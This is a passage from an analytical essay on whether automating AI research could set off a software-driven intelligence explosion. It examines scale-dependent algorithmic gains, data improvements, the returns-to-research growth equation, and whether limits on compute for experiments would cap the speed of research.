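Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs over a similar range, and subtracted an estimate of the error that no model can remove. The remaining error fell as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern transformer, so ten times the compute cuts it by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. As a result, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold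 increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating, they put the ratio at about 77 for the largest models of 2017.

For a typical notable model of 2023 (about 10²² operations), they estimate a 352× gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× from correcting the balance between model size and data, and 2.6× from everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both gains grow with scale. A transformer with the older components improved with compute almost as fast as a modern one, so the many small refinements since 2017 barely changed that rate.

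This makes it misleading to add up scale and insight as if they were separate. Suppose a company that uses transformers multiplies its compute by ten and changes nothing else. To keep up, a company that uses LSTMs would need 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) times its former compute, or about 24 times. Anyone who measures progress against LSTMs would credit a factor of 10 to compute and 2.4 to better algorithms, even though the algorithms hadn't changed. The factor of 2.4 depends on both the transformer and the extra chips. To calculate the split of 59% to 41%, one has to count it as either scale or insight, and the usual method is to count it as insight.

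The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. A steady upward trend against an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that today's models have anything left to gain. Growth in compute also complicates estimates of r, the returns to research effort, because the research workforce grew in the same years.

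Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what would have happened if compute had not grown. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, which it uses, gave a total gain of 21,400×. For a model held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155×, nearly all of it from the transformer. Forethought adds that mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale, since two other groups found that its benefit grew with compute and estimated it at 7× and 20× for larger models.

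The large numbers are extrapolated from experiments that took three days on eight graphics chips, while the result for 2023 applies to models trained with thousands of times more compute. If the gap between the two slopes is up to a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the error at 10¹⁶ operations held at its measured value. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and have hardly tried with large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. I trust the finding that gains depend on scale much more than the figure of 3,360×.

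### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may account for much of the remaining gain. Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran one in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

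Patel and Han argue that the work on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, since big training runs become unstable or run out of memory in ways that small ones don't. Their experiment was too small to capture that benefit.

Choosing better training text also takes insight, and AI systems could plausibly take over that work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could train models on different data and compare them. But most of the newer collections are selected from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from selection are limited. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Synthetic data could relieve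 the shortage, but Patel and Han did not test it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

### How much insight is left?

Defenders of a sharp takeoff can point out that scaling needed insights. If the 352× figure is right, a company that spent 2023's compute on an LSTM would have got a model that a transformer could match with about 0.3% of that compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, its gains came from post-training and from more compute for reinforcement learning. Training models to reason at length was a new idea, and it gave OpenAI a new kind of training to scale.

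That history shows that insights matter, but it does not show that a larger workforce would find them quickly with a fixed supply of chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single idea, the transformer, supplied 72% of the logarithmic gain up to 2023, and one event is not enough to estimate a reliable rate of discovery. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers found most of the clever ideas by trial and error, and would never have found them if compute had stayed expensive. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that current AI systems are strong at exploiting an existing approach, especially where feedback is plentiful, but that it is less clear whether they can invent a new one.

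Human learning gives a better reason to think large improvements are possible. People become fluent in a language after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words that a language model trains on. O'Neill, replying to Patel, accepts that the gap is about a million-fold. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead.

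Larger models would not close the gap between how much data models and people need. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula estimates how much a model's limited size and limited training data each add to its error. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, size adds about 0.08 and data about 0.16. A model with infinitely many weights would eliminate the first term, so it could reach the same error with about 320 billion tokens. That reduces the data needed by a factor of a little over four, but the gap is a factor of a million. A learner that needed as little data as a person would have to follow a different curve.

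The brain is proof that such a learner can exist, but not that a short series of changes to present training would lead to one, or that AI researchers would find those changes soon. Evolution also shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a child does not start from random weights as a language model does. O'Neill objects that the comparison measures "the wrong loop". Pre-training is extremely wasteful, but developers do it once, and the finished model can often pick up a new task from a few examples. A learner that needs less data also may not need less compute, and saving compute would matter most if chips were the limit.

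Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He takes this as modest evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency available for whatever they are trying to do, until somebody tries something different. He still expects a sudden takeoff, because he thinks a future kind of AI will need little training data and far less compute than language models. A takeoff could therefore begin with a replacement for gradient descent on text, even if that method has little room left to improve.

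A more general argument for optimism is that efficiency has improved for over a decade and nobody has found a minimum amount of computation that learning language requires. Mathematicians have proved such minimums for some other problems. For example, any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons. But the unknown minimum for learning language could be close to what current methods use or far below it. Some sources of efficiency have obvious limits. A company can't use more than 100% of its chips' speed, and it can't store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes therefore expects this kind of engineering to keep running into limits.

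Dependence on scale makes past progress a weaker guide to future progress, which could be slower or faster than it suggests. Forethought describes a world in which each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms useful. Progress at fixed compute would then have been slower than the usual estimates suggest, which counts against a software-driven explosion. But today's companies have far more compute than those of 2017, so the set of algorithms now useful to them could be larger than any earlier one. AI researchers might find many improvements there before they needed more chips.

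If effective compute grows 15× a year, it grows 3,375× (15³) in three years. A takeoff that fit that growth into a few months without adding chips would have to get all of it from software. Gundlach and colleagues could account for software gains of about that size between 2012 and 2023, but compute was growing every year, and only 2.6× of their total came from changes they treated as independent of scale. Better data might add another factor of 12, if the result from small models holds for large ones. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to make a comparable estimate for post-training.

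## When does the feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Whether software can improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips depends on two opposing trends. Better software lets a company run more and better AI researchers on the chips it already has. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Economists have studied the same problem in farming, drug development and chip-making, and most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement use an equation from that research.

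### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate others' work or have to wait for it. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

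growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β.

With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. If λ is also 1, the company has to double its research staff to maintain the previous growth rate.

Full automation makes the research staff grow with the software. If the improvements make AI models cheaper to run, software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E doubles whenever A does. If they make training cheaper, the researchers become more capable instead of more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that a doubling of training efficiency makes the workforce worth twice as many researchers, though they call this potentially questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

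growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for Epoch AI in 2025. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it would at the present rate of software progress, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

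With λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, the same loop fades, with each doubling taking 23% longer than the last. The second takes 5.5 months, the ninth takes almost two years, and all nine take about 107 months. Software is still improving by then, but at 15% of the original pace.

The value of 1.40 for λ is odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their combined output by 2.6, so each of them gets more done in a crowd. Ord, following the economist Charles Jones, who introduced the equation in 1995, takes λ to be at most 1. Historical data can't easily separate λ from β, because a steady trend mainly reveals their ratio. If software has doubled 1.39 times for each doubling of research labour, λ could be 1.40 and β 1.01, or λ could be 1 and β 0.72. The loop accelerates in both cases, but at different speeds:

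| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Nine doublings take | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% less time | 17 months | 11× |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 18% less time | 21 months | 6× |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | the same time | 40 months | 1× |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 23% more time | 107 months | 0.15× |

All of these cases start from today's pace, which is mostly the work of human teams, and leave out any jump in research labour when AI first takes over. A large enough jump would matter more than r for a while. Suppose automation suddenly multiplied research labour by 100, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0. Progress would become 100^0.7, or about 25, times faster. The first doubling would take less than a week, and eight doublings would take a little over three months instead of three years. The pace would fall back to its old level after about a year and a half. So a loop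 with r below 1 could still compress years of progress into months. However, automation is more likely to arrive in stages, and the equation assumes that 100 times as much research labour doesn't need more chips for experiments.

### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill compared how fast software improved in three subfields of AI research with how fast each subfield's research workforce grew, measuring the workforce by the number of different people who had published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which the loop fades.

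Counting authors is a crude way to measure research labour. If important ideas came from a neighbouring field that grew faster, the count understates the growth in labour and makes the estimate of r too high. If that field grew more slowly, the estimate is too low. Undercounting by a constant proportion doesn't affect the estimate, because the calculation uses only the growth rate.

A more serious reason to think the estimates are too high is that compute grew along with the workforce, and Ho and Whitfill attribute the resulting progress to the workforce. With a fixed stock of chips, the same growth in research labour would probably have led to less progress.

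But r could also be higher than they estimate. Most estimates cover pre-training and leave out post-training and the software that lets models use tools, where recent gains have been large. These estimates also treat a more capable model as simply more researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If better models have ideas that worse ones would never have, research labour grows faster than A, and the loop is stronger than the estimated r implies.

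The same assumption could fail in the other direction. Suppose that doubling training efficiency made the workforce worth only 1.4 times as many researchers. Labour would then grow with the square root of A, which would halve the effective λ in the loop. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the effective λ would be 0.70, which is below β, so the loop would fade instead of accelerating. Nobody has measured how many researchers a gain in training efficiency is worth, which adds to the uncertainty from the wide intervals.

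Showing that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay from November 2026, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached this conclusion about AI research from their own model. They also found that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. That makes an explosion less likely, but the equation still allows for one. A loop with β at 1.01 accelerates despite steeply rising difficulty if extra research labour helps enough.

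Researchers at Forethought have turned such models into forecasts. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software-driven explosion, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how large and how fast it would be. The main inputs to their model are the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

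Those are years of progress at the recent pace, including growth in chips. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* equates a thousandfold increase in effective compute with one step between GPT generations. If effective compute grows 15× a year, three years bring a little more than one such step and ten years bring nearly four. The forecasts are judgements about uncertain inputs, and the problems with r affect them too. They imply about a 40% chance that between three and ten years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about the same chance that three years or less would.

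### Infinite growth and the time per round

With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them take only about 19 months in total. Under the equation, software therefore becomes infinitely good two months after the ninth doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. As physicists often do, he treats an infinite value in a model as a sign that the model must fail before that point. He is interested in which kinds of loop lead to such a point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

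Ord tests for a singularity by adding up the time each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the current rate of improvement. There is a singularity if the total time from today's level to infinity is finite. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential meets this condition, but Ord shows that the result depends on the form of the equation. If the software level A grows at a rate of A × log A, each doubling is still quicker than the last. Starting from A = 2, the doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. These times shrink too slowly for their sum to have a limit, so A eventually passes any level but never becomes infinite.

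Such growth lies between exponential and singular. Ord suggests that it could arise if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. He admits that this requires a fairly special combination of effects, and that a slight increase in difficulty could undo it. Such growth could arise under much broader conditions once he drops the assumption that AI improves continuously.

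In practice, a company trains a model, then uses that model's work to build the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are too short to hear, and a smooth curve describes them well enough. For AI, the steps may last months or years.

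If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so the total on that date is finite however fast the gains grow, and there can be no singularity. A singularity requires the generation time, which is the time for one round, to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a limited period. For example, if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit within a year. Even a fixed gain per round would then be enough to produce a singularity.

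Ord concludes that one of the main scenarios is growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, and that such growth would probably end once the generation time could not get any shorter.

However, a fixed generation time does not rule out a sharp takeoff. If the AI workforce in the accelerating example improves only every three months, when a new model is ready, and the constants stay the same, software takes about 27 months instead of 17 to improve nearly 400-fold. Progress still accelerates because each round improves software by a larger factor than the one before, rising from 1.4 in the first round to 3.5 in the ninth.

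Ord also notes that the standard model describes the amount of AI labour, not its intelligence. It models a "labour explosion", in which the same kind of researcher gets cheaper. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more effective.

But the standard model also puts no limit on how much speed a company can gain by adding researchers. With λ at 0.7, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues draw on *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, to argue that the equation may not hold for such large increases. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year. With far more researchers, other constraints limit progress, because some problems can't be solved until others are, and hardware can run only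 so fast.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and ten of them are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. Adding researchers can't shorten the project to less than ten days. AI that thinks faster could shorten those steps if they consist of thinking, but not if they consist of waiting for a training run. Trammell's bound therefore rules out a singularity in the equation but not necessarily a takeoff, since research in this example could still go ten times faster. In the title of another piece, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Trammell claims only that such constraints "could delay a technological singularity".

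### When people still do part of the work

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. The condition also applies while humans still do some of the research.

They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency affects further progress in two ways. It makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of the second path is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if

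direct effect of efficiency + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on progress) > 1.

In Chan and colleagues' equation, the direct effect is 1 − β, and the path through capability adds λ. The sum is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so full automation is a special case of this condition. The broader condition is useful because researchers can try to measure each link while people still do much of the work.

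To do so, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

1. **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, so the factor is 1. Research effort here includes compute as well as people.
2. **Research effort gained from capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The factor is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
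3. **Capability gained from efficiency.** Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has gone with a rise of 6.5 points. They assume that the same gain in efficiency would have the same effect.

The condition is then 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x has to be above 0.15. This means an extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive, which is roughly the same as the 17% more effective compute that each point takes. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

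No study has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, its engineers reported that AI multiplied their output about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that gives

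ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken an uplift of nearly 12×. The estimate is probably generous, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and because faster engineering doesn't speed up the parts of research that depend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration over this period.

They also think it is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the benefit of the latest point. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight the whole fourfold uplift, each recent point would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. A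 company would be unlikely to make that change unless the models were useful, though the share may have started very low.

An acceleration that meets the condition can still run out, because the elasticities change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only one part of the training procedure. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute that training needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. A spurt could also end at a natural limit, such as the full speed of a chip.

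AI's gains may also be concentrated in work that can be tested quickly and reliably, which includes much of programming and of making algorithms faster. Rapid improvement there could be enough to speed up efficiency gains while the abilities that matter in most other jobs improve at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

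How much partial automation achieves also depends on whether the remaining human tasks delay the rest. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks. The model multiplies the outputs of the tasks, so more of one can always make up for less of another. If AI did a hundred times as much of the 13%, total output would rise by a factor of 100^0.13, or about 1.8, and it would keep rising as AI did more. But if every task had to be finished before the next stage of research could begin, speeding up 13% of the work without limit would save at most 13% of the time.

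The article leaves such bottlenecks out of the 13% figure, though its authors think they matter. They also show that automation could overcome the drag if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. The threshold then depends on how fast the share of automated tasks grows compared with how fast the remaining human work becomes the limit, rather than on a fixed share of tasks.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

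*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to argue that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures, 15% and 9%, differ by less than a factor of two. Two calculations using numbers from their paper give Naam's range.

The fourfold uplift applies to people's work, so one calculation adjusts for labour's share of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, the gain per ECI point falls from 9% to about 3%, roughly a fifth of what the loop needs. Technical workers in another survey reported uplifts of between 1.4× and 2×. With a 2× uplift and the same adjustment, the gain is about 1.4% per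 point, which is too small by a factor of almost 11.

The other calculation starts from what companies spend. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on all research. If that share is 10%, each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The loop would then have to be five to ten times stronger, as Naam says.

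Both calculations are defensible, but their inputs could be badly wrong. No public data show what share of research spending goes on running AI, so 10% is a guess. If the share were 50% and each point were worth 30% more researchers, the loop would just reach the threshold. The range of 15% to 30% comes from a 2023 study of how far extra computing at run time can replace extra training. That study covers much older models and can't account for a new model's ability to do work that no number of its predecessors could have done.

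The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they took efficiency to grow threefold a year, the same rate as research effort. If efficiency grows tenfold, as Ho guesses for the whole of training, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point. The generous estimate of 9% would then be high enough. With the 1.5% to 3% from the spending calculation, the loop would still be too weak by a factor of about 2.5 to 5. However, research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold a year since companies began using coding agents heavily, which would lower the return.

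The condition also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies spend on chips and data to improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first, so AI progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone weren't enough. This acceleration would be slower than a software-driven explosion because it would be limited by how quickly the industry can build chips and data centres. The second loop also makes it harder to infer the strength of the software loop from a company's overall progress. *Iron Makes Iron* reports an assessment from November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and critics replied that its spending on compute was growing even faster.

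Naam's range is therefore one plausible result among several, and his conclusion that the loop is currently too weak is safer than his estimate of the gap. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the paper, are just as cautious in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how much more their researchers achieve with each new model.

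## Can research speed up without more compute for experiments?

The growth equation includes researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. Nobody can reliably calculate how well a language model trained with a new procedure will perform, so researchers have to train one to find out. A million AI researchers might therefore all have to wait for the same chips.

A larger workforce could still get more out of each experiment by choosing more carefully what to test, catching mistakes in the code before a run starts, and studying the results in more detail. How much faster research can go with fixed compute depends on how well this work can replace experiments.

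### How well labour replaces compute

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm that already has a driver for every car on every shift gains nothing by hiring more drivers, so the elasticity between drivers and cars is close to zero. A power station that can burn gas from either of two suppliers can replace one supplier's gas entirely with the other's, so the elasticity between them is infinite. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other, but when it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

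To see what this means for AI research, let labour and compute both equal 1 today and give them equal weight. The usual formula is then

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/elasticity. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Ten times the labour on the same compute gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times the progress. With unlimited labour the 0.05 shrinks to nothing, and progress still can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.5, or twice the present pace. If they are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½. Ten times the labour then gives 4.3 times the progress, and there is no upper limit.

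At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of powers. Ryan Greenblatt's version is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the labour with the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. With both exponents at 0.5, it gives about 3.2 times.

| Elasticity | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 6× |
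| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | none |

Tom Davidson uses this formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with an elasticity of 0.83 as one example. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to 0.71. The two values give nearly the same result with ten times the labour, but the upper limit on the speed-up is 6× at 0.71 and 32× at 0.83. At 32 times the present pace, a company would make a year's progress in less than two weeks. Small differences in elasticity therefore matter a great deal for a takeoff, but they would be hard to detect from any change in staffing so far.

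The formula also implies that, at an elasticity of 0.5, a company with unlimited chips and today's researchers could at most double its pace. Yet for years AI companies have been increasing their compute far faster than their staff. Either the elasticity is higher than 0.5, or experiments now take so much more compute that companies need the extra chips just to maintain their pace. The example also assumes that labour and compute limit progress equally today. A company with too few researchers for its chips would gain more from the first AI researchers than the table shows.

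In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. With his exponent, 1.6 times the labour gives about 1.3 times the algorithmic progress. He attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, which reduces the overall speed-up to between 1.18 and 1.24 times. It falls a little further because engineering is only part of the labour.

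*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a reason to expect larger gains from full automation. It compares today's AI companies with an imaginary one that has as much total compute but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects that company to make much less algorithmic progress, the paper argues, should expect a large number of fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more. This follows if the elasticity is 1. At 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes progress only 1.8 times faster. Today's companies could well make far less progress without most of their researchers and still gain little from having many more.

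### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, wages rose and compute became much cheaper. A company minimizing its costs should respond by using more compute per employee, and the size of its response shows how easily it can replace one with the other. If the wage rises by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company uses 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

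Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on DeepMind for 2014–2024, OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They fitted the data in two ways.

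In the baseline version, research needs labour and raw compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes. In the other version, research needs labour and near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the company's largest training runs. That estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other, such as taxi drivers and cars.

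The same history supports opposite answers because calculations became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If researchers need compute, companies were shifting towards the input that had become cheaper, as they do when labour and compute are good substitutes. If researchers need frontier experiments, companies were spending a growing share on an input that had become more expensive, even relative to wages. They would do that only if labour was a poor substitute for experiments.

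Suppose a company uses a third as much compute for research as for training, and a useful experiment takes a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. It can then carry out about 333 experiments for each frontier run, or one for every 3,000 researchers if it has a million AI researchers. Better algorithms wouldn't raise that number because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they reduce the compute needed for research and training in the same proportion. The company could train a better frontier model on the same chips, but an experiment at a thousandth of that scale would take as much compute as before.

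If an experiment only has to train a model to a fixed level of ability, however, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the compute it needs. The company could then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs would double, research effort would double whatever the elasticity. The loop would accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1.

Whitfill and Wu examine whether the loop would explode if the compute available for research stayed fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition on r applies. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion would need improvements to get easier to find as software got better. They think this fairly implausible, because in that case human researchers alone could have set one off.

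If the elasticity is exactly 1, fixed compute doesn't cap the speed of research, but for progress to keep accelerating, the returns to research effort (r) have to exceed 1 divided by labour's share, rather than just 1. With Greenblatt's share of 0.55, r would have to be above 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and only the highest would be enough. Their article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, raises the same problem. If compute's share is about two-thirds, the returns to labour alone are about a third of the original estimates, which puts them below 1.

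Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much weight by itself. They have 27 observations (though the years they list add up to 25) from four companies. They had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the frontier-experiments version, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression equation.

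The baseline elasticity of 2.58 is also less stable than they suggest. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make labour and compute complements. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* reports general agreement that the elasticity is below 1, which makes 2.58 an outlier.

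### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

A company can avoid near-frontier experiments if it can predict from small models how a change will affect large ones. Researchers already use scaling laws this way, by training a series of small models, drawing a curve through the results and extending it. Chan and colleagues argue that more research could improve such predictions, and AI researchers would have a strong incentive to do it. If a reliable experiment took a hundred-thousandth of a frontier run's compute instead of a thousandth, the company in the example could carry out about 33,000 experiments instead of 333.

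That would be a one-time 100-fold gain. At a low elasticity, the loop would keep accelerating only if predictions kept improving, so that useful experiments needed an ever smaller fraction of the frontier run's compute. Whitfill and Wu's model treats this fraction as fixed, which amounts to assuming that AI never gets better than people at extrapolation.

Gains that appear only at scale make it riskier to extrapolate from small experiments. A single small test would have badly underestimated the transformer's benefit at scale. But Gundlach and colleagues detected that its advantage grows with scale by comparing small models of several sizes. Researchers can therefore sometimes find a scale-dependent gain with little compute, even if they can't measure it precisely.

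A rough prediction may be good enough to choose between two ideas, but a company about to use months of compute on a new design needs more certainty. Some faults, such as unstable training, may not show up in small runs. AI researchers could therefore use small experiments to reject most bad ideas quickly, but they would still need large ones to confirm the best ideas, and the compute for those large experiments would limit how fast research could go.

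### Training time and data

Even with plenty of chips, a training run takes time, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the last one produced. More chips can process more text at each step, but they can't run the steps in parallel. Trammell makes the general point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra compute lets a company run more experiments side by side, while shortening each one takes something like faster chips.

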